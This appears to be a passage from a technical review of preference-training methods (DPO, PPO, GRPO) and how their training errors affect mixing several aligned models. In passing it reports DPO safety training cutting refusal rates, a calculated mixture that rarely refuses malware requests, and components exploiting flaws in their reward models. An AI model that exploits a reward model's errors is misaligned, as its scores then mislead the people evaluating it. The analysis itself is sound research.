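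For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derive a similarity score from the model's internal states. The score is the inner product of H⁺ and H⁻ minus the squared length of H⁺, where H⁺ is the sum of the state vectors over the preferred response and H⁻ is the sum over the rejected one. They trained models on sets of 512 comparisons from UltraFeedback, chosen by score. Preferred responses lost more probability in sets with higher scores, and gained probability in the sets with the lowest scores. The number of edits needed to turn one response into the other did not predict the loss.

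In the most worrying result, DPO safety training made two chat models refuse fewer unsafe requests. Razin and colleagues sampled pairs of answers from each model and labelled refusals as preferable to compliance. For more than 70% of the requests, both answers were refusals, so DPO often trained the model to prefer one refusal to another. The refusal rate of Llama 3 8B Instruct fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and that of Gemma 2B IT from 80.5% to 54.8%. Training on only the 5% of comparisons with the lowest length-adjusted scores prevented the fall, as did adding a supervised fine-tuning term to the loss, but filtering the data raised the refusal rate more. Displacement also occurred with IPO. Razin and colleagues think displacement may usually be harmless in general instruction-following, where DPO often works well.

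DPO's results also depend on how far the data is from the reference model. Xu and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B on SafeRLHF, a dataset with both helpfulness and safety labels. When the reference had learned only from general instructions, DPO produced safe answers 55.4% of the time. Fine-tuning the reference on the dataset's safe responses before DPO raised this to 71.8%. Removing pairs with two unsafe responses raised it to 80.8%. Also removing pairs with two safe responses raised it to 95.8% but reduced helpfulness. The filtering results agree with those of Razin and colleagues, but removing noisy labels may also explain part of the gain.

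Whether mixing repairs displacement depends on what the other component has learned about the response that gained probability. The table extends the example of responses A, B and C to an equally weighted mixture. Its values are calculated, and nobody appears to have tested the effect on real mixtures.

| Second component | C's probability under the second component | C in the mixture | C if both components were exact |
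|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the reference | 0.10 | 0.56 | 0.06 |
| Has learned to avoid C | 0.001 | 0.11 | 0.006 |
| Prefers B to A, with the same displacement | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.10 |

If the second component has learned nothing about C, C remains the most likely response. A component that actively avoids C partly suppresses it, but C is still about 18 times as likely as it should be. The last row is the most troubling, because each component suppresses the response that the other prefers, leaving only C. This could happen if a developer trains one component on the helpfulness labels of a dataset such as SafeRLHF and another on its safety labels. Mixing would then worsen the displacement on pairs where the objectives disagree.

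### When the network cannot represent the optimum

More data would in principle fix the failures above, but not a failure of the third condition. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) proves that DPO finds the closest approximation to the true reward that the network's log-ratios can express. The measure of closeness weights each pair of responses by how often it appears in the data, so the result depends on which comparisons the developer collected.

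Their example has three responses with rewards of 1, 2 and 0 and a uniform reference. The policy has one parameter, θ, and the responses' probabilities are proportional to e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1, so raising the first response's probability always lowers the second's. If nearly all the comparisons are between the first and third responses, DPO fits them by setting θ to 1/β. At β = 1, the probabilities become 0.67, 0.09 and 0.24. The best response's probability falls from 0.33 to 0.09, and the expected reward falls from 1 to 0.85. Within the same policy family, the KL-regularised objective is highest when θ is about −1, which gives the best response a probability of 0.66 and an expected reward of 1.42. DPO therefore moves θ in the wrong direction even with unlimited data, perfect optimisation and a reference that covers every response. It would move θ in the right direction if most comparisons were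 between the first two responses.

AuxDPO, a correction to DPO by Gopalan and colleagues, adds an adjustable term to the loss for each response in the dataset. These terms absorb the part of the reward that the network can't express, and a penalty keeps them from absorbing the part that should change the policy. The target is the best policy that the network can represent. A training error therefore remains when the models are mixed, because the mixing formula assumes that each model is the optimum among all policies.

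PPO has the same limit on what its policy can represent, but it also uses a separate reward model, so how it compares with DPO depends on which of the two models is too weak. Shi, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, analysed each case assuming unlimited data and exact optimisation. If the reward model can express the true reward but the policy can't express the optimum, reinforcement learning finds the best available policy, and DPO can do worse. If only the reward model is too weak, DPO can do better. If both are too weak, either method can do better.

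The theory was tested on GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters), with another model's harmlessness score as the true reward. DPO did worse than reinforcement learning when the first half of the policy's layers was frozen, and better when the reward model was instead restricted to its last layers. The experiments were small, with three random seeds, but their results agree with the theory.

Shi, Song and colleagues also explain why a policy needs more capacity than a reward model. A reward model only has to score a finished response. At each token, the optimal policy multiplies the reference's probability by exp(q/β), where q for an unfinished response is

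q(y_t) = β · log E[exp(q(next token)/β)]

The expectation is over the reference model's next token, and q equals the reward at the end of the response. A DPO model must therefore learn both which finished responses are good and how every partial response is likely to continue under the reference model.

The effect of limited capacity on mixing is again an inference. When reward differences are small and the policy stays near its reference, the DPO fit is approximately linear in the reward. If two components have the same architecture and reference, and their developers use the same pairs with different labels, the weighted sum of their errors is therefore about the same as the error of a single DPO model trained on the weighted reward. Mixing then adds little error, but comparing the mixture with a retrained DPO baseline would not reveal the error they share. A veto cannot correct this error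 either, because in the three-response example the best response has too little probability, and another component can restore it only by favoring that response.

### How well the implied reward ranks new responses

A mixture generates responses that were not in any component's training data, so the log-ratios must be accurate on those responses too. Multiplying a DPO model's log-ratio by β gives its implied reward, which can be tested on new preference comparisons.

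Shi, Song and colleagues trained DPO models and ordinary reward models from the same GPT-2 checkpoint on 1,000 to 9,000 comparisons. All the models ranked at least 85% of the training pairs correctly, but with fewer comparisons the reward models did better than the rewards implied by the DPO models. They also cite larger experiments on Gemma, Qwen and Llama models by Razin and colleagues (2026), in which DPO learned the reward less well.

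In their theory, part of this gap comes from the simplicity of the reward. If a reward depends on only k of d features, a reward model's squared error can shrink like k · log(d)/n with n comparisons, while DPO's shrinks no faster than d/n. The advantage may be modest, since they cite measurements that put k at 4% to 8% of d, and at 5% of 4,096 features the reward model's rate is still about 40% of DPO's, before constants. It also requires an estimator that searches for the right set of features, which takes a lot of computation. Their error bound for an estimator that needs less computation shrinks only like the square root of k · log(d)/n, which is too slow to prove an advantage over DPO in large samples.

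DPO models can perform much worse on unfamiliar comparisons. Gopalan and colleagues measured how often a model gave the better response the higher score on RewardBench 2, a collection of comparisons for testing reward models. DPO raised this accuracy by 56% for Llama 3.1 8B after training on part of the same collection, but by only 14% after training on UltraFeedback. For Qwen3 0.6B, DPO training on UltraFeedback lowered accuracy by 8%. AuxDPO training on UltraFeedback raised accuracy by 32% for Llama and 18% for Qwen. These tests compare the models' own scores for the responses, not log-ratios, so they measure the implied reward only indirectly.

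The drift also affects abilities that the preference data don't cover. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) reports that both DPO and IPO models became significantly worse at common-sense and maths questions after training on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. An exact optimum could also lose some accuracy if the reward favored other answers, but when a component drifts on maths, the mixture applies that component's full exponent to the drift. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) notes that the implied reward is least reliable for responses to which the reference model gives little probability.

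Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization*, cite a finding that after DPO, the implied reward and the model's own probability agree on which response is better only about half the time. This measure makes DPO look worse than it is for mixing. They attribute part of the disagreement to "premature satisfaction", in which the gradient shrinks before the model ranks the preferred response higher. Suppose the reference's log-probability for the preferred response is 3 lower than for the rejected one, and training has narrowed the gap to 1. With β = 1, the margin is 2 and the gradient has shrunk to 12% of its maximum, although the model still assigns a higher probability to the rejected response. On UltraFeedback, the reference favors the rejected response in about 45% of pairs, even when the reference is itself an aligned model.

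People who will use a DPO model alone can reasonably complain if it still assigns a higher probability to the rejected response than to the preferred one, but for mixing this is often the correct behavior. If 88% of people prefer the first response, the reward difference is about 2, so the exact optimum at β = 1 raises the log-odds of that response over the rejected one by about 2 relative to the reference model. If the reference favored the rejected response by more than that, the rejected response should still be more likely at the optimum.

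HyPO, an alternative to DPO, treats the reference as neutral on such pairs. Yuan and colleagues report that it improves on DPO by a relative 41.2% on average on instruction-following benchmarks. But on the pair above, HyPO's loss is lowest when the preferred response's log-probability is 2 higher than the rejected one's. The margin is then 5, which is 3 away from the exact optimum, and an equal mixture has half that error. A HyPO model may therefore be a better chatbot than a DPO model and still fit the mixing formula less well.

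Other changes to the loss raise the same problem. Some methods drop the reference from the loss, so their models' log-ratios no longer estimate a reward divided by β. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) proposes limiting over-optimisation with a variant of DPO based on the chi-squared divergence. A model trained with this variant breaks the same-divergence assumption, however well the training goes.

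## Where PPO and other reinforcement learning depart from the assumed optimum

PPO trains on responses that the model generates, so it directly adjusts the probabilities of the text a user is likely to see. This avoids DPO's main weakness, but PPO models miss the assumed optimum for other reasons.

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) treats the reference model as a prior belief about good text, exp(r/β) as evidence, and the exact optimum π* as the updated belief. Training then approximates this fixed target. The paper uses this view to distinguish choosing a bad target from failing to reach it. The training error e_i measures only the second failure.

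### Stopping early

Lu and Jiang (2026), in *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, analyse an idealised training step that multiplies each response's probability by exp(η · s) and renormalises. Here s is the response's score and η is the step size. If the score is the reward minus the KL penalty, as in PPO, each step changes the log-ratio u of a response from u to u + η · (r − β · u), up to a constant for each prompt. The log-ratio starts at zero, so after t steps it is

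u_t = (r/β) · [1 − (1 − ηβ)^t]

This is the log-ratio of an exact optimum with a larger KL strength:

β_eff = β / [1 − (1 − ηβ)^t] ≈ β / [1 − exp(−βτ)], where τ = η · t

Early in training, β_eff is close to 1/τ regardless of the β the developer set. The table applies the formula to the helpfulness and harmlessness models from the earlier example.

| Training time τ | β_eff when β = 0.1 | β_eff when β = 0.5 |
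|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.05 | 1.27 |
| 5 | 0.25 | 0.54 |
| 20 | 0.12 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.50 |

After a short run, the two models have nearly the same effective KL strength, so their plain mixture needs almost no correction. Correcting the exponents with the nominal values would give harmlessness about four times the weight of helpfulness.

Some developers rely on early stopping instead of the KL penalty. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) notes that explicit KL penalties often make little difference compared with stopping training once the model reaches a chosen divergence. For a model trained that way, the stopping point is a better guide to the log-ratios than β.

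*Erased, Rerouted, or Rescaled?* (2026) compared policies trained by KL-regularised reinforcement learning with the exact optimum and found that their sensitivities agreed to within 0.009. This is good evidence that training can reach the optimum in a controlled setting, but agreement on one measure doesn't establish that a large chat model's log-ratios are right.

### Leaving the family of optima

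A larger exponent can correct a model that stopped partway along the idealised path, but ordinary gradient ascent follows a different path. Gradient ascent changes a response's logit in proportion to its current probability, because the model rarely samples rare responses and so rarely learns from them.

Suppose the reference gives responses A, B and C probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. A is wrong and earns a reward of 0, while B and C are correct and earn 1. Every exact optimum keeps B three times as likely as C, since they have the same reward. Without a KL penalty, gradient ascent on the three logits changes each one at the rate π(y) · (r(y) − average reward). B is then eight times as likely as C by the time A's probability has fallen to 0.10, and 24 times as likely when it has fallen to 0.01. No exponent can correct this, because B and C now have different log-ratios for the same reward.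 A KL penalty would bring the ratio back to three only if training ran long enough.

Clipping also limits how quickly rare responses can become common. If each round raises a token's probability by at most 20%, going from 0.1 to 0.5 takes nine rounds and going from 0.001 to 0.5 takes 35. Lu and Jiang point out that clipping only removes some terms from the update, and they prove that if those terms are small enough, an update that would have improved the objective without clipping still improves it. Their proof covers the direction of a single step, so it doesn't establish where a run of fixed length ends.

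### Changes to the reward

The log-ratio encodes the reward that the optimiser received, which may differ from the one in the model's description. For example, if a developer clips rewards at 2, a response that scores 5 gets only the probability that a reward of 2 would give it, so the mixture treats it as equal to a response that scores 2.

The effect of whitening, which subtracts the mean reward and divides by the standard deviation, depends on where the KL penalty is applied. In PPO the penalty is part of the reward, so dividing the total by a positive number leaves the optimum unchanged. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a variant of PPO, samples several responses to each prompt and uses their average reward in place of a learned value function. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes a version of GRPO that divides the rewards by the group's standard deviation but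 adds the KL penalty separately. If that penalty had the right gradient, training would settle where the log-ratio equals r/(β · σ), where σ is the standard deviation for that prompt.

The effective KL strength is therefore β · σ, which differs from prompt to prompt, so a single exponent can't correct for it. If correct answers get a reward of 1 and wrong ones get 0, σ is 0.5 when the model succeeds half the time and 0.1 when it succeeds 99% of the time.

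Reinforcement learning can also favor shorter reasoning. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) discounts the reward for a correct answer with each reasoning token used. With a discount factor of 0.999, for example, a correct answer is worth 0.90 after 100 reasoning tokens and 0.37 after 1,000. A user who gives a model trained this way more weight to get better reasoning therefore also favors shorter reasoning.

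### KL penalties with the wrong gradient

Training can apply the wrong KL penalty even when the developer sets β correctly. The KL divergence is an average over the model's own responses, so an update changes both the log-ratio of each response and how often each response appears. If a program estimates the divergence from sampled responses and differentiates that estimate as a loss, the gradient includes the change in log-ratios but omits the change in how often responses appear.

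Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, worked out the consequences for three common estimators. In the table, u is the log-ratio of a response sampled from the current policy π, and ρ is the reference.

| Estimator | Value | Average gradient when used as a loss |
|---|---|---|
| k1 | u | Zero |
| k2 | u²/2 | That of KL(π ‖ ρ), as intended |
| k3 | u + exp(−u) − 1 | That of KL(ρ ‖ π), the opposite direction |

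The gradient of k1 is the gradient of log π, which averages to zero because probabilities always sum to one, so using k1 as a loss adds noise but no penalty. In k3, exp(−u) equals ρ/π, which has an average of one, so the terms k3 adds to k1 reduce the estimate's noise without changing its average. When k3 is used as a loss, those same terms supply the whole penalty. Multiplying them by any constant leaves the divergence estimate unbiased but scales the penalty by that constant.

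GRPO uses k3 as a loss, according to *SeRL* (2025). Tang and Munos show that when the response is a single choice, this leads to a different optimum:

π(y) = β · ρ(y) / (c − r(y))

The constant c makes the probabilities sum to one. The log-ratio is no longer proportional to the reward. The table below gives the difference in log-ratio between a correct response (reward 1) and a wrong one (reward 0) when the reference gives each a probability of 0.5.

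| β | Exact optimum | k3 as a loss | β that would explain the k3 result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.88 | 1.13 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.44 | 0.69 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 3.00 | 0.33 |
| 0.04 | 25 | 3.91 | 0.26 |

The error is small when β is large and the model stays close to its reference. At β = 0.04, the log-ratio is less than a sixth of the value assumed in the mixing formula. If a k3 model and a PPO model are both trained at β = 0.04, mixing them with equal weights would therefore heavily favor the PPO model's objective.

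For single choices, the weighted harmonic mean that Shi and colleagues derive for forward KL is the right way to combine several models trained with the k3 loss, because their 1/π is linear in the reward. It isn't exact for text, because a sequence-level forward KL averages over partial responses sampled from the reference model, while GRPO's penalty uses partial responses sampled from the model in training. Tang and Munos conclude that the k3 token loss isn't part of the gradient of any existing sequence-level divergence.

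Even k2 gives only part of the right gradient when applied token by token, because an early token also affects the divergence at every later position. The full gradient multiplies the gradient of each token's log-probability by the sum of the log-ratios from that token to the end. PPO includes this effect when it subtracts the penalty from the reward and credits each token with the penalized reward that follows.

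Using k3 instead of the correct gradient matters more when the model has to move further. Tang and Munos trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on maths problems with β = 0.001, and the two methods produced similar curves of reward against KL divergence. They then trained an 8B model to imitate a 70B model, starting much further from the target. The correct token-level gradient steadily reduced the divergence, while k3 made little progress.

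Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on maths problems with k1 or k3 in either the reward or the loss. Only k1 in the reward gives an unbiased gradient. Training was unstable in several runs with k1 in the loss, and it partly or completely collapsed at every β with k3 in the reward. The other two choices were stable, and k1 in the reward did better than k3 in the loss. At β = 0.05, its relative advantage was 6.2% on maths and 19.1% on college science questions for Qwen, and 15.9% and 3.7% for Llama. These benchmark scores don't show how close either model came to its optimum.

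Several papers propose fixes. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) multiplies k3 by the ratio of the token's probability under the current policy to its probability under the policy that generated it, which restores the missing part of the gradient. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) combines the value of k3 with the gradient of k2. *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) uses k2, partly because the exponential in k3 can become unstable on long sequences. *Better Estimation of the Kullback–Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* (2025) derives a less noisy estimator whose gradient is also unbiased.

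The mistake persists in *CatalyticMLLM* (2026), which puts k1 in the loss, averaged over the response length T. Dividing by T makes the average gradient equal to the gradient of the average of 1/T, which is nonzero, so the term as written pushes the model towards longer responses instead of towards its reference. Anyone choosing component models should check the training code to see which estimator was used and where it was applied, since a published β doesn't show this.

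### Training without a KL penalty

Many recent recipes omit the KL penalty. *DeepTool* (2026) sets GRPO's KL coefficient to 0.0 when it trains models to use tools, and *DeepSeek-V3.2* reports that a weak penalty, or none, can work better in domains such as mathematics. Without a penalty, the mixing theory has no finite optimum, because the log-ratios grow without limit as the KL coefficient β approaches zero.

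Other recipes penalise divergence from a policy other than the original checkpoint. In its experiments with models trained from scratch, *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) uses the policy that generated the latest batch, which limits each update but not the total distance from the starting policy. Without this penalty, GRPO collapsed when reward came only at the end of a response. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* periodically replaces the reference with the current policy. If training reached the optimum before each replacement, then after K such stages the policy would be proportional to ρ · exp(K · r/β). Its effective KL strength relative to the original checkpoint would be β/K, so resetting the reference weakens the effective penalty, the opposite of stopping early.

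Models trained without a KL penalty may still stay fairly close to the original model. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) compares two ways of training Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on the same maths, science and tool-use prompts: GRPO with a right-or-wrong reward and no KL term, and supervised fine-tuning. As accuracy on the new task rose, the GRPO models kept nearly all their performance on unrelated benchmarks, while the fine-tuned models lost much of theirs. On the science task, GRPO also reached the same accuracy with a much smaller divergence from the original model. A version that learned only from its own correct answers did too, which suggests that the benefit comes from training on the model's own responses and not from penalising wrong ones.

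Shenfeld and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, policy gradient with a right-or-wrong reward converges to the always-correct policy closest to the reference. This policy is the reference with the wrong responses removed and the probabilities of the remaining ones rescaled. Its KL divergence from the reference is −log p, where p is the reference's chance of a correct answer. The divergence is 0.9 nats if the reference solves a task 40% of the time and 4.6 nats if it solves it 1% of the time.

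This result conflicts with *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), which finds that without KL regularisation a policy collapses to the valid strategies that were most probable at the start. In the three-response example, the theorem predicts 0.75 for B and 0.25 for C, while the gradient equations lead to B alone. The results probably differ because the theorem describes an idealised algorithm that alternates between reweighting responses by reward and fitting the policy to the result, which ordinary gradient steps on logits don't do. Shenfeld and colleagues' experiments measure total divergence, which hardly distinguishes the two outcomes (0.92 nats for the first and 1.20 for the second).

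A component with low drift will behave much like its reference on prompts unlike the training task, which helps mixing. On the task itself, the size of the log-ratio depends on how long training ran.

### Lost responses

Korbak and colleagues point out that training without a KL penalty would destroy diversity even with a perfect reward and complete exploration, because the policy with the highest expected reward puts all its probability on the best response, or on several if they tie. In practice, the text becomes repetitive and less fluent.

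A model can collapse onto a few common solutions and still incur only a small KL penalty. *ARMOR* (2026) points out that KL(π ‖ ρ) penalises a model for writing text that is unlikely under the reference, but not for abandoning text that is likely under it. KL(ρ ‖ π) does rise when a model collapses this way, so *ARMOR* tracks both divergences.

In a product of models, this loss in one component can override another objective's preference. In the example, the first objective has no preference between B and C, but the gradient-trained model at one point gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.01, 0.95 and 0.04. If that model is mixed equally with a second component that gives them 0.05, 0.15 and 0.80, the mixture favors B, with a probability of 0.65. If the first model had kept B and C in their original ratio, the mixture would have favored C, with a probability of 0.56.

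The effect could be worse for refusals. Suppose a coding model earns reward only when its program passes the tests, and its probability of refusing any coding request has fallen to one in a million. A safety model refuses a request for malware with probability 0.99. Their equal mixture refuses that request only about 1% of the time. This figure is calculated from assumed probabilities, and a real coding model may refuse malware requests more often than ordinary ones. But a right-or-wrong coding reward does nothing to preserve those refusals, and a user who adds a safety model probably expects it to have more influence.

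### Flaws in the reward model

A component can match its target and still be a poor choice for mixing, because the target includes the reward model's errors. Suppose a reward model overrates confident-sounding answers by 2 units. At β = 0.2, this error multiplies the odds of those answers by exp(10), or about 22,000, in the exact optimum. Mixing equally with a component whose reward model lacks the error reduces the factor to exp(5), or about 150, but if both reward models share the error, the factor stays at about 22,000.

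The training error e_i is zero throughout this example, so the bounds on the mixture's loss do not reflect the flaw. A baseline retrained with the same reward models has the same flaw. Only human evaluation or an independent reward model could reveal it.

Training a model closer to the assumed optimum doesn't always improve it. *Conditioning Predictive Models* cites a finding that, at a given divergence, explicit KL penalties increase the learned reward but not the true reward. A component whose training stopped early fits the mixing formula less well at its nominal β, but it may also have exploited its reward model less.

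### The PPO models in MOD's experiments

Most of these problems could affect the models that Shi and colleagues mixed. For their PPO components, they followed the settings of *Rewards-in-Context* (2024), another method for balancing several rewards, and trained for 100 batches. Those settings are:

| Setting | Value |
|---|---|
| Base model | Llama 2 7B, in 8-bit precision |
| Trained parameters | Low-rank adapters, rank 64, alpha 128, dropout 0.05 |
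| KL coefficient | 0.2 |
| Target KL | 3 |
| Learning rate | 0.00001 |
| Clip range | 0.2 |
| Passes over each batch | 4 |
| Batch size | 8 |

If the batch size of 8 applies to PPO, each component learned from only 800 responses, or 2,400 if each of the three parallel workers had its own batch. Training took 18 hours, which seems long for so few responses, so the batches may have been larger. But even batches of 512 would give each component only about 51,000 responses, and Ziegler and colleagues' model was still well short of its optimum after two million, though on a different task. The effective KL strengths of these components are therefore probably well above 0.2.

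The target KL adds to the uncertainty, because *Rewards-in-Context* doesn't explain how training used it. If a controller adjusted the penalty to hold the divergence near 3 nats, 0.2 was only a starting value and the components may have finished with different values of β. For normally distributed rewards with standard deviation σ, the exact optimum has a divergence of σ²/(2β²), so a divergence of 3 nats implies β = 0.41 · σ. The components' log-ratios would then all have about the same spread, and equal weights would balance the rewards in units of their own standard deviations. This differs from the trade-off in the proof, though it might suit a user better than a shared β.

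Shi and colleagues' retrained baseline used the same configuration as the single-objective models, so it probably stopped early too. This may help explain why the mixture generally scored above the baseline on summarising Reddit posts. No policy can beat the exact optimum on the regularised objective, but the plots show rewards without the KL penalty, and the baseline may not have been near its optimum. Shi and colleagues also scored the results with the same reward models they used for training. If a component had learned to exploit one of them, that would have raised the mixture's score.

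## Measuring the components and judging the mixture

A component's published β is a poor guide to the exponent it should have, because early stopping, overfitting and faulty KL gradients all change the size of its log-ratios. A user who has the component, its reference model and a reward model can measure the log-ratios directly.

### Fitting log-ratios to rewards

For an exact optimum, plotting the log-ratio against the reward for many responses to one prompt gives a straight line with slope 1/β. Other prompts give parallel lines at different heights. To see how close a trained component comes to this pattern:

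1. Choose a few hundred prompts like those the mixture will receive, and sample several responses to each.
2. Add up the log-probabilities of each response's tokens, including the end token, under the component and under its reference. The difference is the log-ratio u.
3. Score each response with the reward r that training used, including any clipping or rescaling.
4. For each prompt, subtract the average log-ratio from the log-ratios and the average reward from the rewards. This removes the unknown constant log Z_i(x).
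5. Fit a single slope to the results from all the prompts.

The least-squares slope is

b = Σ (r − r̄)(u − ū) / Σ (r − r̄)²

where r̄ and ū are averages over the responses to the same prompt. The effective KL strength is 1/b.

Suppose a developer set β to 0.1. The log-ratio should then rise by 10 nats per unit of reward. Four responses to a prompt have rewards of 0, 0.5, 1 and 1.5 and log-ratios of −3, −2, 0 and 3. The slope is only 4 nats per unit of reward, so the effective KL strength is 0.25. If the target β is also 0.25 and the user weight is 0.5, the component needs an exponent of 0.5. Using the nominal β would give an exponent of 0.2, and the objective would have two fifths of its intended influence.

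Each log-ratio lies 0.5 nats from the fitted line. A larger exponent corrects the shortfall in slope, but no exponent can remove the training error that these residuals estimate. Half the residual variance approximates the loss from using the component alone at its effective β. Here that is about 0.25 nats, after correcting the variance for the average and slope estimated from the same four points.

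Four responses are far too few in practice. With 200 prompts and eight responses to each, a residual standard deviation of 3 nats and a reward standard deviation of 0.5 give the slope a standard error of about 0.16, which is small enough to distinguish a slope of 4 from a slope of 10.

A poor fit also changes the best exponent, because raising the exponent also enlarges the residuals. For a component whose log-ratios are uncorrelated with those of the others, the exponent that minimizes squared error is the formula's exponent times R², the share of the log-ratios' variance that the reward explains. R² is 0.95 in the example, so the adjustment is small. If R² were 0.3, the formula's exponent would be more than three times the best one.

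Plotting the points also helps. A curve that flattens at high rewards suggests that training clipped the reward, while one that steepens suggests that training used the k3 loss. Slopes that differ between easy and hard prompts suggest that GRPO rescaled the rewards. Adding response length to the regression shows whether the component favors long answers regardless of reward. A length coefficient of 0.02 nats per token adds 4 nats over 200 tokens, as much as one unit of reward adds in the example.

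### Components without a reward model

DPO leaves no reward model to use in step 3. The user can instead take human comparisons that the component did not train on, compute the difference Δu between the two log-ratios in each pair, and choose the single number b that minimises

−Σ log σ(b · Δu)

where Δu is the preferred response's log-ratio minus the rejected one's. This b estimates β itself, in Bradley–Terry units. If people choose the response with the higher log-ratio 73% of the time when the gap is 5 nats, the reward difference is about 1 and the effective β is 0.2.

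Noise biases the two methods in opposite directions. Noise in the reward scores flattens the line, which makes β look too large. If half the variance in the scores is noise, a component with a true slope of 10 appears to have a slope of 5. Noise in the log-ratios makes the estimate of β from comparisons too small. A large disagreement between the two estimates suggests that at least one of the measurements is noisy.

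### What the fit misses

The regression covers only the responses in the sample. If a coding model refuses requests with probability one in a million, its refusals will not appear among 1,600 responses. A user can add text that the component did not write, since a language model assigns a log-probability to any response. Useful additions are standard refusals, responses from the other components, and responses from the mixture. The mixture's responses matter most, because its loss depends on errors in the text it produces.

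A good fit is also not evidence that the reward is right, because every point will fall on the line even if a component has perfectly learned its reward model's mistakes.

Shi and colleagues judged their components by reward and benchmark scores, which do not show the effective KL strengths. The tests in earlier sections that come closest to measuring these strengths are coarser. One measures how often DPO's implied reward ranks two responses correctly, which checks the sign of the reward difference but not its size. Another compares DeRa with retrained models, which tests the scaling, but mostly through win rates.

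### Choosing a yardstick

Even good components don't guarantee a good mixture, so the mixture needs its own test. The usual comparison is with a model retrained on the weighted reward. On the target objective, the mixture's lead over this baseline π_base is

β · [KL(π_base ‖ π*) − KL(π_mix ‖ π*)]

A mixture may beat the baseline because the mixture is good or because the baseline is further from the optimum. Running the same regression on the baseline, with the weighted reward, helps distinguish these two explanations.

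Retraining at a few weightings is feasible if training the components was. Lee and colleagues report that eleven retrained versions of Llama 2 7B took 101.94 GPU hours and two single-objective models took 18.53, or about 9.3 hours per model in both cases. In their experiments, MAESTRO, the single model that takes the weights from its prompt, matched or exceeded the retrained models after 8.95 hours of training, so a retrained baseline is not an upper bound on performance.

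For a mild KL penalty, the best achievable value on a prompt can also be estimated without training. It equals β · log Z(x), where Z(x) is the average of exp(r/β) over responses from the reference and r is the weighted reward. Ziegler and colleagues used this kind of reweighting to estimate an optimal reward. The estimate needs many more than exp(KL) samples, where KL is the optimum's divergence from the reference. That means many more than 20 samples for 3 nats, which is practical, but many more than 22,000 for 10 nats. Too few samples make the estimate too low on average, so a mixture that appears to beat the optimum suggests that more samples are needed.

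### MOD with PPO components

In their summarisation experiment, Shi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on summaries of Reddit posts, then used PPO to train two components from it, one for summary quality and one for faithfulness to the post. They compared MOD at eleven weightings, using 2,000 test prompts, with the retrained baseline and with rewarded soups, which averages the components' parameters and runs the result as a single model. MOD's trade-off curve generally lay above the other two.

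This task may be easy for mixing. Lee and colleagues also used rewards for summary quality and faithfulness on Reddit posts, and found that the two reward models' scores were almost independent, so there was little trade-off between them.

The objectives conflict more in the Helpful Assistant experiment, which used three PPO components trained for helpfulness, harmlessness and humour. For every pair of objectives, MOD clearly beat parameter averaging, but it did worse than retraining when balancing harmlessness against humour. With all three objectives weighted equally, MOD's weighted reward was 0.44 and parameter averaging's was 0.39, which is the 12.8% improvement reported in the paper's abstract.

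That percentage depends on the zero point of the reward, which is arbitrary. Adding 1 to every reward would leave preferences unchanged but turn the same gain into 3.6%. Averaging also did better at three of the ten mixed weightings that Shi and colleagues report, all with a weight of at least 0.4 on helpfulness.

The table below adds two comparisons that their results allow but they do not make: the weighted reward of the best single component, and the reward from picking one component at random for each conversation, with probabilities equal to the user weights. The weights are in the order helpfulness, harmlessness, humour.

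| Weights | MOD | Parameter averaging | Best single component | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.66 (humour) | 0.41 |
| 0.1, 0.8, 0.1 | 1.14 | 1.06 | 1.27 (harmlessness) | 0.99 |
| 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 | 0.65 | 0.51 | 0.81 (humour) | 0.57 |
| 0.4, 0.4, 0.2 | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.46 (humour) | 0.35 |
| 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.61 | 0.70 | 0.83 (helpfulness) | 0.56 |
| 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | 1.19 | 1.27 | 1.37 (helpfulness) | 1.06 |

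MOD beat random choice at nine of the ten weightings and roughly tied at the other, so multiplying the models works better than alternating between them. But at all ten weightings, at least one component model alone had a higher weighted reward than the mixture. At equal weights, a user who cared only about weighted reward would have done better running the humour model alone, with a third of the compute.

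This doesn't contradict the theory, which is about reward minus the KL penalty. When objectives conflict, their log-ratios partly cancel, so the mixture stays closer to the reference than a specialist does. If the models were exact and the table used the same reward scale as training, the humour model's lead of 0.22 at β = 0.2 would require its divergence to be at least 1.1 nats larger than the mixture's. That is plausible, since the target KL in training was 3 nats. But Shi and colleagues didn't measure the mixture's divergence, so we can't tell from the results whether the mixture earns less reward because it is designed to stay closer to the reference or because it is simply worse.

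A fairer test would compare the models at equal KL from the reference. The user can lower the target β, which scales up the aligned models' exponents and makes the reference's exponent negative, until the mixture's KL matches the specialist's. If the mixture's weighted reward is still lower, the cause is something other than the mixture staying closer to the reference.

### MOD with DPO components

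For safety alignment, Shi and colleagues used positive weights to mix the same two Alpaca-7B components as in their experiment with negative weights. The training data were 10,000 comparisons from BeaverTails, a dataset with separate labels for the better and the safer response. MOD generally did better than parameter averaging and slightly worse than MODPO, a retraining method. They averaged the MODPO results over three seeds. The test used only 200 prompts.

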